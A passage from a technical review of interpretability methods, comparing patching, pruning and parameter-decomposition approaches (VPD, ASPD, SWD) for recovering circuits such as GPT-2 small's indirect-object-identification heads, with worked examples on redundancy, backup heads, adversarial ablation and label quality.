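| Redundancy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
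| Conjunction | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching tests one component at a time. Noising removes one of the pair, which doesn't change the result under redundancy but lowers it by 3 under conjunction. Denoising starts with both removed and restores one, which raises the result by 3 under redundancy but doesn't change it under conjunction. Under cancellation, noising or denoising either component shifts the result by 2. However, a noising search that counts only drops would report A and miss B, because removing B raises the result.

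Pruning looks for the smallest set of components that keeps the logit difference at 3 when everything else is ablated. Under redundancy, it keeps either A or B, chosen arbitrarily. Under conjunction, it keeps both. Under cancellation, it keeps neither, because the logit difference is already 3 with both off. If the search rewards a high logit difference instead of a matching one, it keeps only A in the cancellation case and reaches 5, above the full model's 3.

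VPD's rule is stricter, because the components marked as important must give the right output with any combination of the others on or off. Under redundancy, marking A is enough, since the output is 3 with or without B. Under cancellation, both must be marked, because leaving B unmarked allows A to be on without B, which gives 5, and leaving A unmarked allows B to be on without A, which gives 1. Both must also be marked under conjunction.

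| Case | Noising | Denoising | Smallest sufficient set | Any-subset rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Neither | Both | A or B | A or B |
| Cancellation | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| Conjunction | Both | Neither | Both | Both |

Patching in both directions and pooling the results finds both components in every row. This method fails when there are three components and any two are enough. Removing one leaves a working pair, and restoring one doesn't make a pair, so neither direction finds any of them. Pruning and the any-subset rule would each keep two of the three.

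### How a backup stays in the inventory but goes unmarked

VPD's masks can also be partial, which gives the decomposition another option under redundancy. Suppose the output is 3 × min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the masks on A and B. If both components have a causal importance of 0.5, their masks never add up to less than 1, so the output is always 3. The minimality loss, which adds up each importance raised to the power *p*, then decides between the options:

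| Importance of A and B | *p* = 2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

Early in training, when *p* is 2, the penalty is lowest if each component gets half the importance. By the end, when *p* is 0.4, it is lowest if one gets full importance and the other, B, gets none, even though B could do the whole job on this input.

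B is still in the decomposition, because the subcomponents and the remainder must add up to the original weights. It may also be important on other inputs, where A is inactive. VPD's frequency penalty even favors alternating between the two, because marking A as important on half of the shared tokens and B on the other half incurs a smaller penalty than marking A on all of them. A circuit read from one prompt would then contain only one of the two, while the combined importances from many prompts might show both.

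### The backup name movers

Redundancy in the IOI circuit is harder to detect, because most of the backup heads do little while the name movers are working. Noising one of these backup heads therefore has almost no effect. Denoising probably doesn't help either, because it inserts the head's activation from the original prompt, where the head had little effect.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by first ablating the name movers, but VPD has no such step. It ablates combinations of components it has scored as unimportant, but never one it has marked as fully important. If it marks the components that make up the name movers as fully important, they stay active in every test, so the backups are never needed and their importance stays at zero.

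Leaving out the backup heads seems a reasonable description of what the model does on an ordinary prompt, but it would lower the decomposition's recall. Eight of the 26 heads in the answer key are backups, so a method that found all the others would have 69% recall. Pruning to the smallest sufficient set would tend to lose the two negative name movers as well, which would limit recall to 62%. VPD ought to keep those two, since removing a negative head changes the output. These figures follow from the definitions and assume that each method otherwise works perfectly.

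### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

Testing every combination of components would reveal all these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small. For each combination, it set the chosen heads to their average output, left the rest of the model running, and averaged the logit difference over 30 prompts. It repeated this with five sets of prompts.

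Each head could be added to 512 combinations of the other nine. The "alone" score is the gain from restoring a head while the other nine stay ablated, and the "best" score is its largest gain in any combination. The researchers also ran a version with 26 heads, 23 of which are in the published circuit. That version has about 67 million combinations, so they presumably tested only a sample.

| Head | Class | Alone, 10 heads | Best, 10 heads | Alone, 26 heads | Best, 26 heads |
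|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 2.04 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.98 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 2.59 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.36 | 3.37 |

In the ten-head version, restoring head 9.9 or 4.11 alone does not help, and restoring head 10.0 alone does some harm, but all three help when restored with certain other heads. The heads seem to work in conjunction, because restoring one alone would have had a large effect if they were redundant. The published circuit offers an explanation, because a name mover relies on the S-inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid, and all of the S-inhibition heads among the ten were ablated.

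The effect of restoring head 8.6 depends heavily on which other heads are ablated. In the ten-head version, some backup and negative name movers were still running and could use its signal, so restoring it added 0.47. In the 26-head version, most of those heads were ablated too, and restoring 8.6 added only 0.02. A search that restores one head at a time could therefore rank 8.6 near the top or discard it, depending on how much of the model the researcher had ablated.

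A head's effect can even change sign when it is restored in combination with others. In the 26-head version, restoring negative name mover 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.05, but restoring it in its worst combination lowers the difference by 2.02.

The same data can separate redundancy from conjunction for pairs of heads. The usual measure is:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

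For the invented cases above, this gives −3 under redundancy, 0 under cancellation and +3 under conjunction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* computes it for each pair in all 256 combinations of the other eight heads, and records the largest positive value as synergy and the largest negative value as redundancy:

| Pair | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head 5.5 with an S-inhibition head | 0.383 | 0.003 |
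| Duplicate-token head 3.0 with an S-inhibition head | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 with induction head 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The first three rows fit the published circuit well. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 both send the S-inhibition heads information about where the repeated name occurred, so one can partly replace the other. Each also depends on an S-inhibition head to pass that information on. The last two rows fit less well. The paper describes heads of the same class as mostly redundant, but by its own averages they are more synergistic than redundant.

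The "best" scores should be treated with some caution because each is the maximum over hundreds of combinations, most of which never occur in normal use. The ten-head version also left out backup heads. The paper interprets the negative scores of head 9.6 in some combinations as backup behaviour, although Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as a main name mover. The experiment is therefore good evidence that single-head restoration misses heads that work in conjunction, but it provides little evidence about redundancy between name movers and backups.

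### "The princess lost her crown"

No comparable enumeration exists for parameter decomposition, where a prompt can involve hundreds of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues instead used an optimiser to search for the subcomponents their four-layer model needs to predict "her" after "lost" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

They kept the decomposition fixed and learned new causal importances for this one prediction. Training rewarded a high probability for "her" and penalised the number of subcomponents kept. In the simplest version they multiplied each subcomponent by its importance, so that everything unimportant was off at once. In another version they also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks on the unimportant subcomponents. Each graph below is the set of subcomponents left over, with the probability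 of "her" under each kind of mask:

| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Pruning for sufficiency found six subcomponents that are real parts of the mechanism. They form two short paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" through the first MLP and the last attention layer to "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" in the third layer's MLP and makes a pronoun more likely. Both paths are among the strongest connections in the graph of 150 subcomponents, and deleting one subcomponent of the gender path from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The same six subcomponents also predict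 "her" in "The lady lost her crown".

The six-piece graph leaves out all query and key pieces. With those switched off, the last attention layer should spread its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". In the 150-piece graph, a key piece at "princess" helps direct attention to the previous token. The six-piece graph can do without this step because a third of the signal from "princess" is apparently enough.

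Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test with "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the princess graph. With these 160, the model still gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. Pruning for sufficiency again kept six subcomponents, which failed under adversarial masks. Four of the six carry gender information, but they are active in both male and female contexts. When run on the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The researchers suggest that the male pronoun may be the model's default unless something overrides it.

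### Does the result discredit other circuits?

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary, which would cover much of the circuit literature. They consider such subnetworks unfaithful because the subnetworks omit components that the model depends on.

Part of their case is weak. Their own 150-piece graph has the same fault they find in graphs pruned without an adversary, which often score much better than the model itself. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off, compared with 0.895 for the six-piece graph and 0.586 for the model. Both graphs overshoot because the training objective rewards any increase in the probability of "her". An objective that required the graph to match the model's probability would have penalised this. ACDC's usual KL divergence does that, so its circuits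 don't necessarily overshoot.

The comparison under adversarial masks isn't quite even either. Training prepared the 150-piece graph, but not the six-piece graph, for the kind of adversary used in the evaluation, which takes four optimisation steps. A stronger adversary would probably reduce the 0.443 too, since the damage to the full decomposition grew rapidly with the number of steps.

A further prompt provides better evidence because the full model was also ablated in the ordinary way. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Deleting the pruned graph's layer 1 attention output pieces from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the model clearly uses them. Deleting the same pieces from the pruned graph leaves the probability at about 1.000 if everything outside the graph is off, but it falls to 0.021 under adversarial masks. An essential step would therefore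 have appeared unnecessary under the usual sufficiency test, while the adversarial test correctly showed that it was needed.

Results from other circuits support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for a damaging set of heads was also a worst-case test, although it removed heads from inside the circuit. The IOI circuit did badly on it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that pruned circuits can misrepresent a model even when the model was trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes its circuits unusually easy to read.

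Still, Bushnaq and colleagues' examples cover only a handful of prompts in one small model, and their pieces are much smaller than heads. An adversary that can adjust hundreds of pieces separately has far more ways to do damage than one that can only ablate the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit. Learned masks quite likely leave out components the model uses, but the broader conclusion about most published circuits needs to be tested on those circuits.

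### Is worst-case ablation a fair test?

The six-piece graph gives "her" a probability of 0.969 under random masks, so the combinations that break it must be rare. An adversary can exploit noise from inactive mechanisms to find such combinations even when a circuit is a good description.

VPD normally limits this by making the adversary reuse the same choices on many inputs, but here there is only one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the adversary control only the subcomponents that the original decomposition had marked as important on the prompt. The thousands of others vary at random. This removes most of the opportunity to exploit such noise.

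Their only guidance on how much robustness is enough is practical. They suggest considering which ablations people will perform when they study or edit a model, and requiring the explanation to hold for those. If an explanation fails only under a very specific combination of ablations on a very specific input, a shorter but slightly incomplete description may be worth accepting.

Their strongest reason for wanting more than sufficiency is that explanations of single prompts should combine. If *S*₁ explains one prompt and *S*₂ explains another, the model should still give the right output on both prompts with all of *S*₁ and *S*₂ switched on. Otherwise one cannot build an account of the whole network from accounts of individual behaviours. A simple check would be to run the princess and prince prompts, each with both sets of six pieces switched on, and see whether the pronoun is still right.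 A failure would be harder to dismiss than one under adversarial masks, because somebody might need this combination.

The adversarial test is fair if the researcher claims that the model's other pieces don't matter for this prediction, and that claim fails the test. The test is irrelevant to the weaker claim that six pieces are enough to produce "her", which the result of 0.895 supports. Circuit papers usually test the weaker claim, but they often go on to describe the circuit as the way the model does the task, which requires something closer to the stronger claim.

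### The other 144 subcomponents

The adversarial graph has 150 subcomponents and the small one has six. It isn't obvious that the additional 144 all belong to the task. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 probably play some role, since the optimiser would otherwise have removed them. They suggest that the six subcomponents in the small graph raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress other paths that would predict different words. They did not try to explain the full adversarial graph.

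This looks like cancellation on a large scale. One component promotes a rival word, another suppresses it, and switching off both does no harm. The adversary removes only the suppressor, so adversarial pruning has to keep it. If that accounts for many of the 144, then deciding whether they belong to the circuit raises the same question as deciding whether the negative name movers belong to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues included those heads, so a decomposition that returns suppressors should match their circuit better than pruning for sufficiency does.

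The comparison with IOI is limited because the two tasks are scored differently. IOI's logit difference involves only two names, so a piece that suppresses an unrelated word doesn't affect the score, while the probability of "her" depends on every word in the vocabulary. Using the logit difference between "her" and "his" would probably have given a much smaller graph. Many of the 95 pieces shared with the prince graph may contribute equally to both pronouns, and a targeted search that contrasted the two prompts would ignore pieces that behave the same on both.

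Most of the 158 subcomponents in the graph for the bracket prompt seem to specialise in closing brackets or other delimiters, which makes them good candidates for task components. But the graph also contains a layer 3 attention output subcomponent that is necessary for the task but not specific to it, since it appears to set the general size of the activations. Removing it ruins the prediction, while removing the graph's other attention output subcomponents in that layer only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498.

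The correct circuit for the princess prompt is unknown, so recall and precision can't be calculated. The query and key pieces suggest that six pieces are too few. The 150-piece graph could include most of the real mechanism and still have low precision, depending on whether suppressors and general-purpose pieces count as part of that mechanism.

### What decomposition itself misses

Parameter decomposition works by finding inputs on which the model can do without a piece. It therefore has trouble separating mechanisms that the model uses on nearly every token. Suppose a matrix contains two such mechanisms, with write directions *u*₁ and *u*₂ and read directions *v*₁ and *v*₂. Their sum can also be written with two mixed pieces:

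*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ = ½(*u*₁ + *u*₂)(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ + ½(*u*₁ − *u*₂)(*v*₁ − *v*₂)ᵀ

If both mechanisms are always important, VPD never ablates either of them. The original pair and the mixed pair then give the same output on every input, so the reconstruction losses don't favour the original. A few inputs that need only one of the mechanisms would make the losses favour the original pair, but training has to find and use them. Targeted discovery can also miss always-active parts, because they may behave the same on the original and corrupted prompts.

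Reconstruction error hides other components. Under adversarial masks, the 150-piece graph gives "her" a probability of 0.443, less than the model's 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph still lacks some of the relevant computation. Pruning considers only pieces with an importance above zero, so it cannot restore a piece that the original decomposition wrongly gave zero importance on this prompt. The adversary doesn't control those excluded pieces either, so the test is less strict for components that the decomposition has already missed, which could easily include a backup component.

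Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the connections in these graphs from gradients, which can understate influence through attention heads, as attribution patching does. Their clustering method joins subcomponents only if they tend to be important at the same token position. In IOI, a previous-token head works at "went" and an induction head at the second "John", so a decomposition could recover pieces of both heads and still fail to group them into one mechanism.

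### Components that belong to no named task

All these comparisons begin with a task that someone thought to study. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, argue that this is the main limitation of searching by behaviour. This method works well if the behaviour is known in advance, but it cannot explain the whole model because it never examines weights outside the named circuits. It also gives only a partial view of the weights it does find, since the same weight can do different things in different circuits.

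The princess graph uses at most 150 of the roughly 10,000 live subcomponents in the model, so even a perfect search on this prompt would leave more than 98% of them unexplored. Searching more prompts would cover more subcomponents, but only for behaviours that researchers already suspect.

A decomposition can suggest behaviours to investigate. In theirs, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed six subcomponents of one MLP matrix that activate on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely elsewhere. They therefore chose emoticons for an editing experiment, where changing what one of these subcomponents writes made the model predict a surprised face after such characters. They admit that the example is cherry-picked, but someone working from a list of standard tasks would probably not have looked for this behaviour.

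Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examine individual weights instead of learned pieces. They set one weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change over a large sample of text, and have a language model describe those places. This needs no task, but it is a form of noising, so it misses redundancy just as noising a single head does. If other weights can compensate for the one set to zero, that weight will appear to have no effect. Single weights also seem to be the wrong unit for an ordinary model like GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70m, a comparable small model, only 0.4% of the sampled weights had a description that held up reliably on new text.

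## Which approach gives clearer explanations

An explanation of a network can be clear because it has few parts, because each part has a role that a person can name, or because it shows how the parts compute the result. The published IOI circuit is clear in the first two ways, with 26 heads in seven named classes, but less clear about how the heads compute the result. For example, Wang and colleagues showed that head 8.6 attends from the final "to" to the second "John", but not what in the head's weights causes this.

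Whole-network decomposition can address that question, but it produces many more parts. The most detailed attempt on IOI so far is the September 2026 decomposition of GPT-2 small into 442,368 rank-one parts.

### How ASPD ties weights to activations

Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together. An encoder turns the residual stream vector *r* at each token into a set of features, few of which are active at a time. Each piece of the weight decomposition is on exactly when the feature with the same number is active, so feature 101 turns piece 101 on and off.

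Training minimises two errors at once:

loss = |*Wx* − sum of (*v* · *x*) *u* over the pieces that are on|² + |*r* − *r* rebuilt from the features|²

The first term requires the active pieces to reproduce what the matrix *W* does to its input *x*. Many sets of pieces could do that, so the second term narrows the choice by tying each piece to something the activations represent. VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, while ASPD compares outputs at the matrix itself, so its training signal doesn't pass back through all the later layers.

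In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one encoder, and the attention output matrix shares another with the two MLP matrices. Pieces 101K (key) and 101V (value) read and write different directions, but because they share an encoder, they are active on exactly the same tokens. If both seem to respond to names, that counts as a single observation.

### From heads 3.0 and 5.5 to head 8.6

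A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of a query vector at one and a key vector at the other. Both vectors are sums over pieces, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of pieces. For the final "to" attending to the second "John", the term is:

(*v*_q · *x*_to) × (*v*_k · *x*_John) × (*u*_q · *u*_k) / 8

The dot product of two write directions uses only the block of each that belongs to the head. Each block has 64 entries, and the term is divided by the square root of that number, 8. If the two readings are 3 and 4 and the dot product is 2, the term is 3 × 4 × 2 / 8 = 3, which multiplies the attention weight on "John" by about 20 relative to the other tokens. Cao and colleagues ranked pairs by the size of this term to find which pieces make a head attend where it does.

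The analysis started with the two heads that detect the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token head 3.0 attends to the first "John". Pieces 1178Q and 1178K contribute most, and both are active mainly on "John", so the head matches the name with itself. One of its main output pieces, 224O, is active on repeated tokens, including names.

Induction head 5.5 detects the repetition in another way. Previous-token head 4.11 first uses its piece 5690O to mark "went" as a token that follows a name. At the second "John", head 5.5 matches 164Q, which is active on names, with 5897K, which is active on tokens that follow names. It therefore attends to "went" and writes its result through 228O, which Cao and colleagues label "name induction".

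They checked these two output labels on sequences of 60 random tokens followed by the same tokens, either in the same order (for induction) or shuffled (for duplicates). A piece scores highly if it is more active in the second half than in the first. Among the pieces that take at least a quarter of their input from the relevant head, 224O ranked first for duplicates and 228O ranked fifth for induction.

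Both signals then reach two value pieces of S-inhibition head 8.6, 2861V and 101V. 224O is the third-largest contributor to 2861V among head 3.0's output pieces, and the fourth-largest to 101V. 228O is the third-largest contributor to 2861V among head 5.5's output pieces, and the largest to 101V. Both value pieces are active on names and pronouns, and more strongly on ones that have occurred before. Tests on natural passages supported this description for both pieces, but tests on random word lists supported it only for 101V.

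At the final "to", head 8.6 also has to attend to the second "John". It does so with 14Q, which is active on prepositions, and 101K, which responds to names and more strongly to repeated ones. When Cao and colleagues deleted this pair from the weights and recomputed the head's attention, the attention to the second "John" fell substantially.

### What the pieces add to the list of heads

The same procedure gives an account of one head from each of the six main IOI classes:

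| Head | Query pieces | Key pieces | Output pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, previous token | 5740Q, 440Q: after a name | 341K: names | 5690O: after a name; 5608O: after names like "John" |
| 3.0, duplicate token | 1178Q: "John" | 1178K: "John" | 224O: repeated name |
| 5.5, induction | 164Q: names | 5897K: after a name | 228O: name induction |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | 14Q: prepositions | 101K: names, more strongly if repeated | 223O: suppress certain names; 6080O: a name comes next |
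| 9.6, name mover | 254Q: prepositions and verbs linked to a person | 293K: names | 3796O: female name comes next; 17O: male name comes next |
| 11.10, negative name mover | 238Q, 48Q, 263Q: prepositions and verbs | 267K: names | 60O: suppress female pronouns; 30O: male name comes next |

The class label "previous-token head" oversimplifies 4.11, as its row shows. The head seems to attend to the previous token more strongly when that token is a name. Part of its attention comes from pieces that are on at nearly every token of the prompt, but when Cao and colleagues deleted the name-specific pieces instead of these, attention from "went" to "John" changed the most.

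The pieces may also reveal a connection missing from the published circuit, which links heads 3.0 and 5.5 only to the S-inhibition heads' values. Cao and colleagues describe the key piece 101K as also taking input from these two heads. But their ranking covers only the value pieces, and 101K shares its switch with 101V, so this connection needs to be tested separately.

In name mover 9.6, the value piece at "Mary" with the strongest effect on the answer is 740V, which is active on words for women. It promotes the output piece for female names and suppresses the one for male names. This suggests that the head carries forward the name's gender more than the name itself. Cao and colleagues found no piece specific to "Mary".

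Gender can't be the whole mechanism, because it would not help the model choose between "Mary" and "Alice". Name movers also copy nearly any name they are given, so the head must contain information about which name it is, perhaps spread over many pieces with small effects. The single prompt in this analysis has one male and one female name, which makes gender look more important than it would across the whole task.

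### Why this is not a test of recall

Cao and colleagues describe the published circuit as their blueprint, and they used it to choose both the heads and the token positions. Their full account of the IOI analysis covers only the six heads in the table, all from that circuit. They didn't look outside the known heads. The account also leaves out the backup name movers and all the MLPs, although 24 of the 72 decomposed matrices belong to MLPs.

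The rankings have the same limitation. 224O ranks third among the pieces of head 3.0, but that does not show how it compares with pieces of heads that nobody examined. Cao and colleagues could have summed the effects of each head's pieces on the logit difference and ranked all 144 heads by the total. That would have given a recall figure, and perhaps some candidates missing from the answer key.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explain everything. Besides the overly general piece in head 5.5, they found many pieces for tokens that follow names. Only a few of these matter on this prompt, and the researchers don't know whether the others differ subtly or are duplicates.

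The deletions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Cao and colleagues report how each deletion changes a head's attention, but not how it changes the model's preference for "Mary". And ASPD's pieces do not have to add up to the weight matrix, because the method leaves out the loss that VPD uses for this.

A one-number example shows why that matters. Suppose a "matrix" multiplies its input by 5. ASPD could learn two pieces that each multiply by 5, one that is on in news text and one that is on in computer code. Exactly one piece is on at a time, so the output is always right, but the two add up to 10. Subtracting the news piece from the real weight leaves 0, which breaks the computation for code as well as news. The deletion therefore disrupts news text even though the news piece was never a separate part of the weight. VPD would rule out this decomposition because leaving both pieces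 on gives 10 instead of 5.

In a separate experiment on one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues measured how precisely deletions affect a chosen feature. They chose a feature of the matrix's output, deleted the pieces that affected it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. The chosen feature accounted for 4% of the total change, about three times as much as when they deleted randomly chosen pieces, so the pieces do affect particular features. Because there are tens of thousands of features, 4% is better than it sounds, but the deletions were still far from precise, since most of the change was in other features.

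### One computation in several heads

ASPD's account of IOI still goes head by head. Bushnaq and colleagues instead asked whether a computation belongs to a head at all. They studied the six heads in layer 1 of their four-layer model and found three kinds of attention that each involve more than one head:

| What attends to what | Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
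| Any token to recent tokens | 316, on at 97% of tokens | 329, on at nearly every token | Most, head 1 most strongly |
| Any token to earlier punctuation and line breaks | 316 | 119, on at 16% of tokens | Most, at different distances |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs to an earlier "it" or "there" | 308 | 218 and 485 | Mainly head 3, also head 5 |

The first row has the best evidence. Head 1 is the model's standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query subcomponents made little difference. The heads also mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. One mechanism seems to control which positions the heads attend to, while each head copies different information from those positions.

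A list of heads would contain one previous-token head and several weaker ones. It wouldn't show that these heads share a mechanism, or that head 1 also takes part in the attention to punctuation, through the same query subcomponent and a different key.

The third row gives an unusually specific account. Subcomponent 308 reads strongly from most forms of "to be", but VPD usually marks it as important only when an "it" or "there" comes earlier. This makes sense because a query piece has no effect without a matching key. The match is crude, since the model often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Both the rule and its failures would be hard to notice from average attention patterns alone.

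The evidence for the second row is weaker because Bushnaq and colleagues inspected how the pair contributes to attention on example prompts but did not report an ablation for it. Subcomponent 316 is also active almost all the time, and VPD has trouble separating mechanisms that are almost always active, so what looks like one previous-token mechanism could be a mixture of several.

Nobody has tested whether the IOI heads share mechanisms in this way, although ASPD's pieces would make the test easy. Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Cao and colleagues deleted 14Q and 101K and recomputed attention only for 8.6. Recomputing it for all 12 heads in the layer would show whether 8.10 depends on the same pair. If it does, the published list has two entries for one mechanism.

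### Intruder tests

All these accounts depend on labels such as "names" or "after a name". An intruder test is the usual way to check whether a piece has a coherent label. The test gives a language model several passages in which the piece is active and one in which it isn't, and the model must pick the odd one out. With five passages in total, guessing gives a score of 0.20.

Two groups have applied the test to VPD, with apparently opposite results. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided they counted a subcomponent as active only when its causal importance was above 0.1. In Cao and colleagues' tests, VPD scored 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, close to guessing. The table gives Cao and colleagues' scores, with error margins of 0.02 to 0.04. The transcoder in the table replaces a single matrix instead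 of a whole MLP.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with ASPD's local loss, importance above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The two groups agree more than it seems from the headline numbers. On GPT-2 small, VPD scores 0.53 and the transcoder 0.54 when both use a threshold of 0.1. The groups disagree about the two larger models.

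Several differences in the set-up could explain it:

- **What they decomposed.** Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 matrices of a small model together. Cao and colleagues split one matrix in each model, and in the two larger models that matrix was in a middle layer.
- **How long they trained.** Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion tokens, and Cao and colleagues used 2 billion.
- **How they tuned it.** Bushnaq and colleagues developed VPD on the model they report. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three of theirs. They also tried adjusting the sparsity automatically, which didn't help.

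The choice of a single matrix probably matters most. In a deep model, the other layers can make up for much of the damage to one matrix, so the final output gives VPD little training signal. Adding a loss at the matrix itself raised the scores to 0.38 and 0.34, which fits this explanation. On Gemma-2-2B, two VPD pieces shared 44% of the token types on which they were active, compared with 3% for ASPD. VPD seems to have failed to decompose the matrix, rather than decomposed it into pieces that are hard to read. This is still a serious weakness, since a method that works only on a four-layer model can't explain the models people use.

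ASPD's high scores also need careful interpretation, because the test uses only the passages in which a piece is on, and an autoencoder feature controls when that happens. The score would be the same if the directions that the piece reads and writes were meaningless. Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they paired each piece with the output feature it affects most and asked a language model whether the two have similar meanings. Random pairs score 0, and the best possible score is at most 2. ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2 small, 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.61 on Qwen-3-8B, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. What an ASPD piece writes is therefore related to when it is on, though not very closely in Gemma-2-2B.

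There also seems to be a trade-off between making pieces readable and making them add up to the weights. When Cao and colleagues added VPD's loss for matching the weights to the transcoder, its intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen-3-8B. Adding a version of the random-ablation loss instead lowered it to 0.18 and 0.22. After these results, they left both losses out of ASPD without trying them on it. They still consider the ablation loss valuable because it pushes pieces to be independent of each other. Their IOI account gives readers clearer labels, but less assurance that the labels describe separate parts of the weights.

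### Circuit size under Sparse Weight Decomposition

Clarity in the sense of few parts is easier to measure, but the result depends on what one counts. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose counting individual connections. A rank-one piece of an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small normally reads from all 3,072 inputs and writes to all 768 outputs, so it has 3,840 connections. Their method, SWD, approximates the matrix as a product of two sparse matrices:

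*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes a few outputs. An optimiser chooses which entries to keep, so that *AB* gives nearly the same outputs as *W* on sample text. This stage does not use any circuit task.

Yan and colleagues choose a task, such as IOI, Greater-Than or Docstring, only after that. They rank the units by a gradient estimate of their effect, keep the top ones and set the rest to their averages. They then count the connections in the smallest circuit that retains a given share of the behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they match the methods to within 0.001 on how much each replacement raises the language model's loss before pruning.

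For one MLP output matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the matched replacements were:

| Method | Tokens used to fit it | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD, half as many nonzero entries as *W* | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
| VPD variant | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

At this matched fidelity, SWD needed fewer connections than the transcoders and the VPD variant on all four tasks, and it used less than 1% of the data they used. Ordinary VPD never got close enough to the original model to be included, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so the comparison used a variant that learns from the matrix's own output. Ordinary VPD's failure here, like the low intruder scores, suggests that it works poorly on a single matrix in a deeper model.

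A sparser version of SWD gives the most striking result. On Greater-Than, with discarded units set to zero, it needed 12,303 connections to retain all of the behaviour, compared with 184,320 for the smaller transcoder. However, the two are not matched, because this version raises the language model's loss by 0.0083, about 16 times as much as the transcoder does.

Much of the 15-fold gap also comes from the size of the units. The transcoder's total is exactly 48 features with 3,840 connections each. An average unit in the sparser SWD has 768 connections, so its circuit probably has about 16 units, a third as many. Each unit is five times smaller by design, but it is not obvious that a unit with 768 connections is easier for a person to understand than one with 3,840.

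A control experiment shows that a circuit can be small without its units being meaningful. Yan and colleagues also split the matrix exactly using random perpendicular directions, unrelated to what the model learned. These random units needed more connections than SWD, but on IOI they were competitive with it in the number of units. IOI is an easy test for a single late MLP because the model barely needs any one of them for this task, so almost any few units will appear to be enough.

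SWD's advantage was less consistent when the methods replaced a whole MLP. It often still needed fewer connections, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons by number of units.

Yan and colleagues also checked, on a much smaller scale, whether the units have roles that can be named. They asked GPT-5.5 to describe the passages that most strongly activated each of six high-ranking units from a Greater-Than circuit. Four of the six descriptions were about numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the excerpts they quote are about lobsters, so a unit labelled "measure" may do something quite different in other text.

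### Short accounts and finer ones

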